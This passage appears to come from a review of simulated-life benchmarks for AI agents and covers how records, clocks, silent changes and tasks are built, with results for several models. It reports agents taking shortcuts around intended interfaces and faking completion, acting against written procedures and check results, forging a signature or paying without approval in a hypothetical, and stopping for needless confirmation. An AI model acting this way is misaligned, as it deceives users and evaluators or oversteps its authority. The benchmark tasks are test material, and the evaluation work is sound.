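One event can leave records in many apps, and those records have to agree. Jang and colleagues achieve this by describing each event once. Their desktop belongs to Michael Scott, the manager of a paper company's branch in the American comedy series *The Office*. A single file describes his finances, contacts, routines, trips and events, including a dinner at a seafood restaurant at 7:30 p.m. on 28 March 2026. Separate programs use the dinner entry to generate the table reservation, the bank charge, the calendar event, a message asking his colleague Jim what to wear, and a web search for "how to be charming at dinner." The full desktop has about 42,000 database rows, including 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions.

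Agents operate this desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and can also type commands. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 55.4% of the 184 tasks, the most of six models. Its rate was 66% on tasks with one app and 36% on tasks with seven or more. These results all concern one person's computer, whereas *PersonaCUABench* (2026) gives agents the same task for many simulated users.

Jang and colleagues could draw on a character whom television writers had already invented. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LifeBench*, generate the life as well, working down from a year to single activities:

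1. A language model builds a person from anonymized survey data and a collection of character descriptions, adds 20 to 30 relatives, friends and colleagues, and places the person's home, workplace and other regular locations on a real city map.
2. The model chooses up to ten storylines, such as a health problem or a promotion, and arranges them over a year. It breaks each one into smaller events until every event lasts less than a day.
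3. For each day, one model proposes activities that fit the person's plans, habits and mood. A second model checks the proposal for overlapping times, looks up travel times on a map service and checks whether venues are available. The first model then revises the day.
4. Another step estimates how likely each activity is to leave a message, call, photo, note or calendar entry, and generates records according to those odds. Some activities leave no trace.
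5. The pipeline adds unrelated material, such as advertisements and random conversations.

Suppose the first model plans lunch across town at 1 p.m. and a haircut near home at 2 p.m. If the journey takes 50 minutes, the second model should reject the plan before any record of it exists. Checking the plan first is easier than correcting a calendar entry, a payment and three messages afterwards.

For *LifeBench*, Cheng and colleagues generated a year of life for each of ten people, with an average of 5,149 events and about 8,000 phone and health records per person. Generating everything in order took 58 hours per person, about 40 of them for the daily activities. Running parts of every stage in parallel cut the total to eight hours. For the daily activities, they generated different fortnights at the same time, assuming that activities two weeks apart are independent once the year's plan is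 fixed. *LifeBench* uses these records for 2,003 memory questions, so it is not a simulated-life benchmark itself, but its method could supply the seed data for one.

*Claw-Anything* builds a simulated life one event at a time, in chronological order. It starts with a short sketch of a person, such as a senior engineer on Saudi construction projects who works six weeks on and two weeks off. In each round, the pipeline picks an event template, and a language model adapts it to the person and the existing records. The model then adds the resulting emails, appointments and log entries to the world. At chosen rounds, the pipeline saves a copy of the world, and a model writes a task for that moment, along with a reference solution and a grader. The tasks then go through automatic filters, a trial run in which a strong agent follows the reference solution, and human review.

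The finished worlds cover more than three months of activity. Each task involves 10.1 linked services on average and comes with about 192,000 words of records and logs. None of the six similar benchmarks in the paper's comparison has more than about 12,000 words. In 150 of the 200 tasks the agent works entirely from a command line, and in the other 50 it must also operate a simulated Android phone.

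GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding in 34.5% of single attempts. It solved 53.5% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 20.0% all three times. Its single-attempt success rate was 40.2% on the command-line tasks and 17.3% on the tasks with a phone. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so current agents would probably do better on both benchmarks.

The pipeline behind *Claw-Anything* also produced 2,000 worlds for training, with people who do not appear in the test. The researchers collected 1,500 successful runs in these worlds and used them to train Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. Its single-attempt success rate rose from 9.8% to 33.5%, almost level with GPT-5.5. However, the training and test worlds came from the same pipeline, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that pipeline as well as more general skills.

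### Planting misleading and outdated records

Real mailboxes contain old information and irrelevant messages. *Claw-Anything* deliberately adds conflicts between sources and noise. In one type of conflict, a calendar or official page shows no problem, but a chat message does. The more trustworthy source can depend on the person. For a delivery rider, a recent message from other riders may be better evidence of a closed road than the navigation app. The noise consists of everyday activity, such as drafting an email and discarding it. Some of it appears only in the logs, and some leaves deleted notes or canceled to-dos in the apps. Success rates fell as the share of noise and the number of conflicts increased.

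The pharmacy example can do the same on a small scale. On Monday morning, before the woman writes to her agent, the world contains these records:

| Place | Record | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy's web page | Closes at 6 p.m. on Thursdays | Current opening hours |
| Notes | "Dad's pharmacy: open till 8 on Thursdays," last edited 14 months ago | Outdated opening hours |
| Email, last Friday | The prescription is ready; a relative must bring the patient's identity card | Unstated requirement |
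| Email, last week | Newsletter from another branch, which closes at 7 p.m. | Irrelevant but similar information |
| Calendar | The woman is at a conference all Thursday | Reason she can't go herself |
| Messages | Her brother mentions that his new office is near the pharmacy | Clue about whom to ask |
| Pharmacy's internal records | Prescription status: "ready" | Starting point for the final check |

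An agent that relies on the old note might tell the brother that he can go at seven, an hour after the pharmacy closes. The trap is fair because the agent can discover the error by noticing the note's date and checking the pharmacy's own page, which is a better source. If the page gave no hours, the agent would have to guess or ask, and the task would test something else.

### Common faults in the records

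Generated records also contain unplanned contradictions. Cheng and colleagues measured three kinds automatically. They could match 83% of the mentions of people and relationships to the person's social network, and 83% of the places to a real map. Only 75% of the journeys had a plausible duration, meaning one close to the map service's estimate or with an explanation such as heavy traffic. But human reviewers judged at least 96% of the entries they read to be reasonable. The reviewers probably missed some errors, because an entry about a café that doesn't exist looks normal. The automatic check can also be too strict, since it counts any new acquaintance as an inconsistency.

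In a test of actions, an accidental contradiction can lower a careful agent's score. Suppose a generated contact card places the woman's brother in another country. An agent that notices this might sensibly ask someone else to go, but the grader would still count only the brother as correct. In *Claw-Anything*, the model that writes the grader receives only the information created for the task, without the noise. This keeps irrelevant records from confusing the model, but it also prevents the model from detecting a record that accidentally changes the right answer.

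Simulated records can also be too predictable. Cheng and colleagues found that details such as sleep and diet varied too little from day to day, and that people fit their stereotypes too closely. An agent could then guess a habit from someone's job or age without reading the records. Li and colleagues note that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less work on measuring its diversity, complexity and fidelity.

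Sometimes the agent can find the answer without using the apps as intended. The wording of a task may give it away, so Cheng and colleagues used a language model to remove questions that contained their own answers. The agent may also know the answer from its training. A model trained on text about *The Office* may know who Jim is, although it still has to look up how much the simulated Michael Scott usually tips. *Qwen-AgentWorld* avoids this problem in some of its training worlds by inventing all the facts, so the agent has to search for them.

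Agents can also take a shortcut by bypassing the screen. In *MyPCBench*, Claude models sometimes used typed commands to fetch data directly from the apps' servers. On one task, an agent did this for 55 rounds and never opened the three projects it was supposed to. Builders who want to test screen use therefore have to decide whether to let agents reach the same data from the command line.

Removing a source and rerunning the task shows whether the agent needs that source. *Claw-Anything* reports such a test on tasks designed to depend on particular sources. Success fell from 21.0% to zero without the activity logs, from 24.0% to zero without the tools for other services, and from 16.0% to 2.0% without phone access. Agents could still complete a few of the phone tasks from the command line.

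### Freezing and resetting

Once the records are ready, the builders save the world so they can restore it before every run. Otherwise, one agent's payment would lower the balance that the next agent finds. Jang and colleagues save a snapshot of the whole virtual computer after its first start and return to it before each task. They can also rebuild the data from Michael Scott's file. The programs that write the records use fixed random seeds, so the same file gives identical data if the builders also fix the reference date. That date defaults to the day of the build, so two builds a week apart would otherwise differ.

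The agent also needs to know the simulated date. *Claw-Anything* puts a fixed date in the agent's instructions for each task, because an agent that used the real date could treat next week's appointment as months old. A tester can likewise save the starting state of a model-run world, but the simulator may still respond differently to the same call in a later run.

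## Running the clock and changing the world

A restored snapshot holds a single moment. To simulate a week or a month, builders add a clock and a script of events. They also decide what the clock does while the agent is working, which determines whether the test can detect an agent that is late, impatient or unaware that something has changed.

### What happens while the agent thinks

In the simplest worlds, including *τ-bench* and AppWorld, nothing happens until the agent acts. An agent faces the same conditions whether it takes two seconds or two hours to decide, so a slow server doesn't affect the results. However, the agent can't be late and has nothing to wait for. It also has little reason to look at the same page twice, because only its own actions can change it.

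Other worlds jump from one scheduled moment to the next. The clock stops while the agent handles Monday's messages, then moves to Tuesday. *VibeLifeBench* and *OptionWorld* fit weeks into one run this way. They can test whether an agent keeps a commitment for ten days or acts before a deadline on the 14th, but not how fast it works, because thinking takes no simulated time.

In Gaia2, the clock keeps running while the model generates text. An agent that answers slowly can miss a deadline, and one with nothing to do has to decide how long to wait. The results therefore depend on the speed of the server as well as on the model. A simulated month would also take a month to run unless the benchmark skipped periods when nothing happens.

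### A month in 24 stages

*VibeLifeBench*, from August 2026, has 200 tasks, 20 in each of ten areas such as travel, renting and home renovation. The median task covers 29 simulated days and the longest about 111. Formally, a task has five parts:

$$\tau = (W_0, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{K}, P, R).$$

- $W_0$ is the starting state of the world, which comes from the seed data for each app.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is the timeline of events. It consists of stages (a median of 24), with the events in each stage in order of time.
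- $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of services in use, out of 22 mock services with 288 tools. The median task uses seven.
- $P$ is the persona and workspace: files about the user, her preferences and what the agent may do without asking.
- $R$ is the rubric, a set of checks $c_i$ with weights $w_i$. The median task has 58.

The world changes by the rule

$$W_j = \mathrm{apply}(W_{j-1}, e_j, a_j), \qquad a_j \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathrm{obs}_j, H_{j-1}).$$

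Here $e_j$ is the next event in the script, and $a_j$ is everything the agent does in response, which may be a long series of tool calls. The agent chooses these actions based on what it sees in that turn, $\mathrm{obs}_j$, and its history and notes, $H_{j-1}$. Three of the four kinds of event give the agent a turn. The fourth, a mutation, only changes the records, so $a_j$ is empty.

| Kind of event | Number | Share | Agent gets a turn? | Example |
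|---|---|---|---|---|
| User message | 2,247 | 30.1% | Yes | The user asks how to carry insulin on a plane |
| Notification | 1,925 | 25.8% | Yes | A scheduled reminder |
| World observation | 1,798 | 24.1% | Yes | A report that visa rules have changed |
| Mutation (silent change) | 1,483 | 19.9% | No | A flight's status changes to "delayed" |

The mutations let a tester measure whether an agent checks things without a prompt. Suppose an agent books a flight on day 3. On day 10 the script marks the flight as delayed in the airline's records, and on day 11 the user asks about something else. The tester knows when the record changed and that no message mentioned it. If the agent's itinerary shows the new time on day 12, the agent must have looked at the flight again. If the airline had sent a notification, the same itinerary would show only that the agent reads its messages.

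A mutation doesn't wake the agent, so the agent can't notice the change until another event gives it a turn. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents check for changes once they are awake, but not whether they would set an alarm to check the flight.

The agent also gets hints about some of the 1,483 changes. *VibeLifeBench* describes one task in detail, a 20-day trip to Japan with the user's parents. In the published part of its timeline, the airline silently swaps the aircraft, but an advisory follows. A fake email demanding a visa fee also arrives silently, but the agent is then asked in a notice to judge whether it is genuine. Even with these hints, the models failed to choose new seats after the swap and did not refuse the fake fee in any run.

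### Scores over a simulated month

The builders ran each of seven models three times on every task, using OpenClaw as the harness and each model's strongest reasoning setting. Scores range from 0 to 100 and include partial credit. The last two columns show the percentage of stage-by-stage checks that each model passed early and late in the timeline.

| Model | Average score | Best of three runs | Worst of three runs | Checks passed, first third | Checks passed, last third |
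|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 23.8 | 52.0 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 47.4 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.5 | 35.6 | 20.1 | 42.5 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.5 | 34.3 | 20.3 | 46.8 | 34.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.4 | 29.9 | 20.9 | 45.9 | 32.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 18.4 | 42.2 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.1 | 24.7 | 17.7 | 42.6 | 27.4 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the best score of 32.5 is probably out of date. Newer models may still get worse over the timeline, since all seven tested models did. Each model's pass rate was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower in the last third of the timeline than in the first.

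If agents pass fewer checks late in a run, they may be forgetting, but the late checks may also be harder. A late check can depend on a silent change from the week before and on a budget the agent should have been updating since the first day, so one early mistake can cause several later failures. Testers could separate the two explanations by saving a correct state two-thirds of the way through and starting fresh runs from it. If the pass rate recovered, earlier mistakes would be the main cause.

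Tasks that spanned more days did not get lower scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was +0.02 between a task's score and its length in days. It was +0.28 for the number of events and −0.26 for the number of stages. The near-zero figure for days is expected when the clock skips ahead, because a quiet fortnight can be a single step in which the agent reads nothing and has no chance to make a mistake. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent could work for two busy months as well as for one.

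The builders also grouped the checks by type of ability. Models passed 16.0% to 33.6% of the checks on proactivity and 18.5% to 32.0% of those on carrying a change through to the rest of a plan. These rates are rough because the builders assigned the categories by matching keywords in the checks' names. About 42% of all failures fell outside the named categories. The rates also don't measure how many silent changes an agent missed, since an agent may notice a delay but fail to update the itinerary.

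### A new closing time at the pharmacy

The pharmacy example needs a silent change that matters only to an agent that looks again. Suppose the brother agrees to collect the prescription at 5 p.m. on Thursday, an hour before the pharmacy closes. The script could then run as follows:

| Simulated time | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The woman asks the agent to get the prescription picked up | User message |
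| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | She asks it to move a dental appointment | User message |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Her brother writes that he can go at 5 p.m. on Thursday | Notification |
| Wednesday, 1 p.m. | Thursday's closing time on the pharmacy's page changes from 6 p.m. to 4 p.m. | Mutation |
| Wednesday, 5 p.m. | She asks for a restaurant near her conference | User message |
| Thursday, 8:30 a.m. | A calendar reminder appears for the conference | Notification |
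| Thursday, 4 p.m. | The pharmacy closes and stops handing out medicine | Mutation |

The agent has two chances to find the new closing time, on Wednesday afternoon and Thursday morning, when it is awake for other reasons. If it opens the page, it can ask the brother to go earlier or find someone else. Otherwise the brother arrives an hour late.

The script tests rechecking only if the page changes after the agent first reads it. If the page changed on Tuesday, an agent that first opened it on Wednesday would find the correct hours right away. The same could happen in the timeline above if the agent didn't read the page until Wednesday afternoon. A stricter script would change the closing time only after the agent had read the old one, but the event would then depend on the agent's actions as well as on the clock.

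### Deadlines on a running clock

ARE, the platform behind Gaia2, supports such scripts. It can schedule an event for a fixed time or for a set delay after another event. In an example from Froger and colleagues' conference slides, the agent emails the user's friends to find a time for a party. The friends reply after different delays, and the agent must wait for all the answers before booking. The delays have to start from the agent's email because the designers can't know in advance when the agent will send it.

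A separate setting determines which events trigger a notification. By default, the agent receives notifications about high-priority events but not minor ones. A tester can therefore use this setting to make an announced change silent without rewriting the scenario.

Some Gaia2 tasks have deadlines of a few minutes. In one, the agent must message the colleagues the user will meet that day to ask who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. Ordering immediately or much too late is wrong. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses Gaia2 to train models, says that the grader gives each required action a time window, measured from the events the action depends on. The same project rewrote the agent's instructions to make waiting for notifications clearer, since an agent may fail such a task only because it doesn't know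 how to wait in that harness.

Because the clock runs during reasoning, more thought can lower the score. Froger and colleagues tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning:

| GPT-5 setting | Tasks with many actions in order ("Execution") | Tasks with time limits ("Time") |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers then froze the clock while the models were generating text. On the time-limited tasks, GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%, so GPT-5 outscored Claude only when generation time didn't count. GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the tasks with the clock frozen, so speed was only part of the problem. The harness also limited the scores, since some tasks need several actions within a narrow window and the agent could make only one tool call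 at a time.

A running clock can penalize a model for faults in the service that hosts it. To avoid this, Froger and colleagues pause the simulation during outages and rate limits, then move it forward by the time the response should have taken. Ordinary differences in server speed still count, which is reasonable for comparing products people can use today but less so for judging what a model could do on faster hardware.

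GPT-5 with high reasoning also has the best overall result on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, at 42.1%, but the newest entry dates from 30 September 2025. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports later scores on four of Gaia2's seven categories: multi-step execution, search, adapting to changes and time limits. Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged 46.9% and reached 25.0% on time limits. The researchers' system, in which a coordinating model assigns work to helper agents, raised these scores to 53.9% and 37.5%. Its best average was 55.5%, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the helper. GPT-5's original results average 47.3% over the same four categories, so the overall gain is modest, but newer agents no longer fail all the time-limited tasks.

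Such tests are slow because much of the time is spent waiting. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay with a hybrid clock, which runs in real time while the agent or one of its background jobs is busy and jumps to the next event when everything is idle. Programs that check the computer's clock get the simulated time. An agent can therefore schedule its own check for Thursday morning and resume when the simulated Thursday arrives, which the script of *VibeLifeBench* doesn't allow.

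Jung and colleagues checked whether these jumps affect results. They ran 50 Gaia2 scenarios seven times on each of three setups, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent. On the time-limited scenarios, the jumps compressed simulated time by a factor of up to 4.3. Two runs of the same scenario, one on the hybrid clock and one on the original, ended differently about as often as two runs on the same clock.

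### Actions whose effects come later

An agent may also have to wait for the results of its own actions. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home with 17 types of device, where temperature, humidity, light and air quality respond to the devices that are switched on. Time moves in steps of 0.1 seconds. At each step the simulator adds up the effects of all running devices, so two air conditioners cool a room faster than one. The same starting state and actions always produce the same result.

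The clock normally keeps pace with real time, but the simulator can also fast-forward, which makes scheduled actions practical to test. If a user asks the agent to turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes, the agent has to read the remaining running time, work out when the cycle will end and schedule the command. The simulator then fast-forwards to that moment and checks whether the lights are off.

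Seo and colleagues tested 18 models on 600 requests, half of them impossible to fulfill. Scheduling was the hardest category. GPT-5.1 carried out 86% of the feasible direct commands, such as setting an air purifier's fan to full speed. Its success rate was 60% when an action had to happen at a stated time, 72% when it had to happen after a device finished its cycle, and 56% when several devices had to be coordinated. GPT-4.1, which answered much faster, scored 84% on direct commands but 50%, 46% and 34% on the three kinds of scheduling.

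Delayed feedback explains part of this gap. When a direct command is invalid, the agent receives an error message, and in more than 40% of the successful direct-control runs the agent recovered from such an error. The scheduling tool only confirms that it has saved the plan. If a command fails an hour later, the agent gets no notice, as on real smart-home platforms, and has to check again to discover the failure it caused.

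Asking agents to review their schedules, before or after the commands ran, helped little. They recovered from at most 18.5% of their failures on tasks tied to the end of a device's cycle, and from none on tasks that coordinated several devices. When the system immediately told them that the scheduled commands had failed, they recovered in 55% to 67% of cases, so they could often repair mistakes but rarely found them by checking.

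A precise clock can also produce misleading failures. On indirect requests such as "It feels too sticky here", GPT-4.1 scored 44%, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 62%. One cause was that GPT-4.1 made lights fade to their new level over two or three seconds, although its instructions called for immediate changes. The simulator checked the brightness before the fade finished and marked it wrong. With a three-second delay before the check, GPT-4.1 also scored 62%.

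### Watching and waiting

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how well agents wait. Its 100 tasks take place on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar and a job site. In one task, the agent must watch a jobs page, apply if a new role mentions a certain software skill, and tell the user. By default, each simulation lasts ten minutes, and the clock starts only when the agent opens the first page, so a slow start-up doesn't count against it. A speed setting can stretch the same events over a longer period.

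The agent must report the event at the right time. In 38 tasks it only has to watch and report, and in 42 it must also act, for instance by opening each conversation to look for a file. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the simulation ends. Without these tasks, an agent could pass many of the others by waiting nine and a half minutes and then claiming to have seen the event.

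The researchers compared two ways of waiting. One tool, "sleep", pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds, and the agent must then check the page again. The other, "wait for", takes a description of the event to wait for. A small program then checks the page's text for changes every second and calls the language model only when something new appears. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

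| | "Wait for", 10 minutes | "Sleep", 10 minutes | "Wait for", 40 minutes | "Sleep", 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 75% | 68% | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 s | 42.3 s | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

Agents with the "sleep" tool often paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, so longer waits took many calls. They reacted slightly faster than agents with "wait for", but they also gave up more often. In the ten-minute version, GPT-5.4 passed 95% of the tasks without an event when it used "wait for" and 70% when it used "sleep". In some of the failures, it stopped watching and correctly reported that nothing had happened yet. On tasks that required action, however, it did better with "sleep" (60%) than with "wait for" (50%), perhaps because watching one page doesn't reveal a file inside an unopened conversation.

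### Do silent changes reward constant checking?

A developer who knows that a benchmark contains silent changes could simply instruct an agent to reread every app at every turn. The agent would find more of them and might get a higher score, but it could be slow and expensive in daily use. A small calculation shows when this objection applies. Suppose an agent checks a page every $\Delta$ days, each check costs $c$, important changes occur $\lambda$ times a day, and each day of delay in noticing one costs $\ell$. An average change goes unnoticed for $\Delta/2$ days, so the total daily cost is

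$$\frac{c}{\Delta} + \frac{\lambda \ell \Delta}{2},$$

which is lowest when

$$\Delta^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda \ell}}.$$

If checks carry no penalty, the agent should check constantly. The best interval between checks also depends on how often things change. If important changes are 100 times as common in the test as in the user's life, the best interval in the test is a tenth as long, and an agent tuned to the test would check ten times too often in real use. Realistic timing is therefore important, and Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is artificial. They placed the key events at random and let a language model choose the times of the others.

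Some of these benchmarks don't penalize agents for reading. Gaia2 allows unlimited reading, though each read uses up time on its running clock. *VibeLifeBench* reports tool calls and tokens next to the score but doesn't deduct points for them. In the Japan task, the agent's standing instructions are to read everything at the start of each stage. An agent that follows them may find silent changes, but the task doesn't test whether it would make a habit of checking without being told.

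As in *OptionWorld*, more tool calls did not guarantee a better result on *VibeLifeBench*. GPT-5.5 made the most calls, 332 per run, but came second. Feng and colleagues had their coordinating model reconsider the helpers' assignments at fixed intervals. Shorter intervals improved results on tasks with changing conditions but could lower the overall success rate by disrupting the work.

Penalties for needless action solve a different part of the problem by discouraging unnecessary messages and bookings. On one day of the Japan trip, the agent learns that a travel pass is cheaper to buy on arrival, and the correct response is to do nothing. In Gaia2, an agent fails if it makes the wrong number of changes, so it can't send every message twice to be safe. Under such rules, an agent can still reread the whole mailbox every hour without lowering its score.

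These benchmarks can also reward an agent for being passive. GPT-4o passed 95% to 100% of the *SentinelBench* tasks in which nothing happened, but only 12% to 14% of those that required action. To discourage excessive checking, a benchmark has to limit the number of checks, as *OptionWorld* does, or report their cost, as Maldaner and colleagues do. One of Maldaner and colleagues' tasks tells the agent to watch for unread messages without opening any, because the senders would see that someone had read them.

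The pharmacy example can cover both problems if the tester adds a second version in which the closing time stays at 6 p.m. An agent that always warns the brother to come before four would succeed in the first version but make him rearrange his afternoon for nothing in the second. An agent that rereads the page on Thursday morning can act correctly in both with one extra tool call. The tester should also record how often each agent opened the page, because an agent that looked twice and one that looked 200 times would otherwise score the same.

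## Choosing and writing the tasks

A simulated world with records and a clock could support thousands of different errands, but builders have to pick a few dozen or a few hundred. Their choice affects which agents score well. An agent that compares flights well but fills in benefit forms badly will look strong on a benchmark with mostly flight-comparison tasks.

### Where tasks come from

The easiest way to get tasks is to invent them, as Zhang and colleagues did for all 192 targets in *OptionWorld*. An author who plants a problem also knows its answer. But researchers write about the lives they know, and they favor errands that are easy to imitate and check. Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, call the second tendency "mockability bias", which makes errands that involve several services, messy records or vague wishes too rare. Using real requests doesn't remove this bias,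 since Jang and colleagues had to drop the ones their simulated computer couldn't fulfill.

Logs of AI use show what people ask for. Liu (2026) derived 138 tasks from daily AI use for *AgencyBench*, and Koc and colleagues drew on more than ten million requests to build *ShellBench*. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) instead bases its mix of tasks on public signals of demand, and freezes each release so that results stay comparable.

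Usage logs are limited as a source of tasks because people mostly ask a product for what they think it can do. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, about 73% of messages to ChatGPT in July 2025 probably had nothing to do with work, so the logs cover plenty of daily life. Yet practical guidance, writing and information made up more than three-quarters of all requests. A chatbot that mainly answers in text will have few bookings in its logs, even if its users would have liked to hand over many. Logs also leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. Google's ATLAS study partly addresses these gaps by matching the non-work part of 15 million anonymized interactions to the activities in the American Time Use Survey, so readers can see which parts of the day people rarely bring to an assistant.

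Builders can also ask people to describe something they had to get done. For *HandsOffBench*, Chua (2026) collected 32 everyday projects from people with diverse backgrounds. Such descriptions include the order of the steps and the practical constraints, which a single logged message usually lacks. But each project takes a lot of work to adapt, so the sample stays small. People also probably remember major events, such as a house move, better than routine chores, such as repeated phone calls about a water bill.

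Time-use surveys cover the whole day, including activities that don't involve a computer. But a diary entry such as "household management, 40 minutes" lacks a request, records and a desired result, so someone has to invent them. Time spent is also a poor guide to where people want help, because they spend hours eating and watching television and don't want an assistant to do either.

### LifeVal, a survey turned into tasks

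OpenAI's *LifeVal*, announced on 2 November 2026, measures how well AI helps with everyday tasks such as finding childcare, managing money and dealing with government paperwork. In *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean programmers' forum, 박정환 (2026) explains how OpenAI chose the tasks. The company took a list of activities from the American survey and the Multinational Time Use Study, then asked a demographically representative sample of 3,995 people how much they would want a personal assistant's help with each task. This produced a set of 169 tasks.

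OpenAI also published a 16-page paper, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 summarizes in *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026). The summary gives different counts, 148 tasks and just over 3,800 respondents. According to the summary, the survey asked people what they would pay for a perfect assistant to do each task. For the selected tasks, the answers totaled $1.7 trillion a year among American consumers. Unless the researchers corrected for income, this measure gives richer households more weight, which is a problem for tasks like applying for food assistance.

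In one sample task, the user wants a full-time nanny, and the agent has to screen résumés and pick three candidates who know first aid, don't smoke and charge $25 to $30 an hour. In another, the user wants a flight from Chicago to Geneva on 9 March, with at most one stop, paid for with credit-card points. The agent can also use the user's past conversations with ChatGPT, where an allergy or a parent's diabetes may have come up months earlier. When the researchers removed this kind of background from the tasks, performance fell sharply.

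Two graders, both running on GPT-5.6, score each attempt. One checks whether the agent did the task, for example whether it bought the ticket or only pretended to. The other gives a zero if the agent took a shortcut through the environment's code. Human experts reviewed the material in at least three rounds.

It is unclear whether LifeVal has a world that the agent can change. As 박정환 points out, OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the environment in which the runs take place. 新智元 describes an agent that opens a browser, logs in to sites and fills in forms inside a "reinforcement learning environment," which suggests that at least some records change. But an agent can write a shortlist of nannies or a meal plan without changing anything else. Neither account establishes whether the testers can set a starting state and read the end state, so LifeVal is a good example of how to choose tasks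 but may not be a simulated-life benchmark.

| Model | Released | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

OpenAI averages the scores for the attempts at each task, then averages the 169 task scores with equal weight. The scores may include partial credit, so 80.6% doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6 Astra finished four tasks out of five. Most of the rise came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and scores have been nearly flat since July. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 reached 82.6% at an estimated $9.65 per attempt, and GPT-6 Astra reached 82.5% at $20.04.

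OpenAI used LifeVal throughout the year to decide what to improve, so part of the rise in scores may reflect adjustment to these particular tasks. The public examples are also easier than the average task. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) lists scores of 93.1% for choosing a kindergarten, 98.0% for organizing flood volunteers and 90.4% for planning a diabetic parent's meals, all well above the best overall average. OpenAI has not released the full task set or the grading code, so nobody outside the company can run another company's model on the benchmark. The examples are closely tied to American life. They include a Texas application for food assistance and a house search in one Pennsylvania county, although one of the two time-use studies covers many countries.

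### From a request to a testable task

A request like "please make sure Dad's prescription gets picked up" is too easy if the agent only has to forward it to the brother. Builders usually make it harder by putting a condition in the records instead of the request. In the pharmacy example, last Friday's email mentions the identity card and links to the pharmacy's collection rules, which also require a relative to have the patient's written permission. An agent that reads the email but not the linked page will send the brother with only the card, and the pharmacy will turn him away. This is as fair as the outdated note about opening hours, since the rule is one click from an email the agent has every reason to read.

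Attachments are another good place to hide a requirement. Suppose a user sends a spreadsheet of last year's travel budget and writes, "Plan this year's trip the same way." The spending limit appears only in the spreadsheet. The tester can then add a revision, such as leaving two days later, and check that the agent moves the flights and hotel nights but keeps to the limit. Revisions expose agents that start over and lose what the user had already settled.

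The permission rule also makes the steps depend on one another. The father has to sign a note before the brother can use it, and the brother has to fetch it before going to the pharmacy. When the closing time moves from six to four, all of this has to happen earlier. In Chua's projects, later stages likewise depend on earlier decisions, calculated values and files the agent has produced. A builder can test whether one step depends on another by changing the earlier value. If doubling the travel budget doesn't change which hotels are acceptable, the budget and the booking are separate tasks.

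A wrong route should be tempting and leave evidence. Here the agent could write the permission note itself and sign the father's name. That would take one tool call, and the brother might never notice. Another wrong route would be to pay the courier without the woman's approval.

Such temptations have worked on agents in office tasks. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Chen (2026) gave agents 65 jobs in simulated companies, each with a written procedure of 20 to 124 pages. Agents followed plausible requests from inside the company instead of the procedure. They also carried out required checks and then acted against the results. The best of 30 model configurations passed 36.2% of its trials. Chen changed the rules and thresholds for every task so that agents couldn't rely on what they remembered from another handbook. Someone writing the pharmacy task could likewise vary the document that the relative must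 bring.

The builder also has to decide what the agent may do without asking. 机器之心's *AI Agent为什么总是不稳定？* (2026), an article on *LiveClawBench*, describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 found the right information but failed the task because they stopped for confirmation before sending an email or submitting a form. If the instructions don't specify whether the agent may send the email, the failure is partly the task writer's fault, because a cautious agent and an incapable one would both leave it unsent.

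### Proving that a solution exists

Hidden rules, links and traps can combine to make a task impossible by accident. For *LiveClawBench*, three experienced reviewers independently examined every task. They judged whether it was solvable, ran it from start to finish, read what agents had done in it and checked the grading logic. The team repaired or removed any task that failed this review.

Writing out one complete solution is the simplest proof. For the pharmacy errand it could go like this:

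1. On Monday, the agent reads the email and the collection rules. It asks the brother whether he can go on Thursday, and asks the father to sign a permission note.
2. On Wednesday at 10 a.m., the brother offers to go at 5 p.m. on Thursday. The agent tells him to collect the note and the identity card from their father first.
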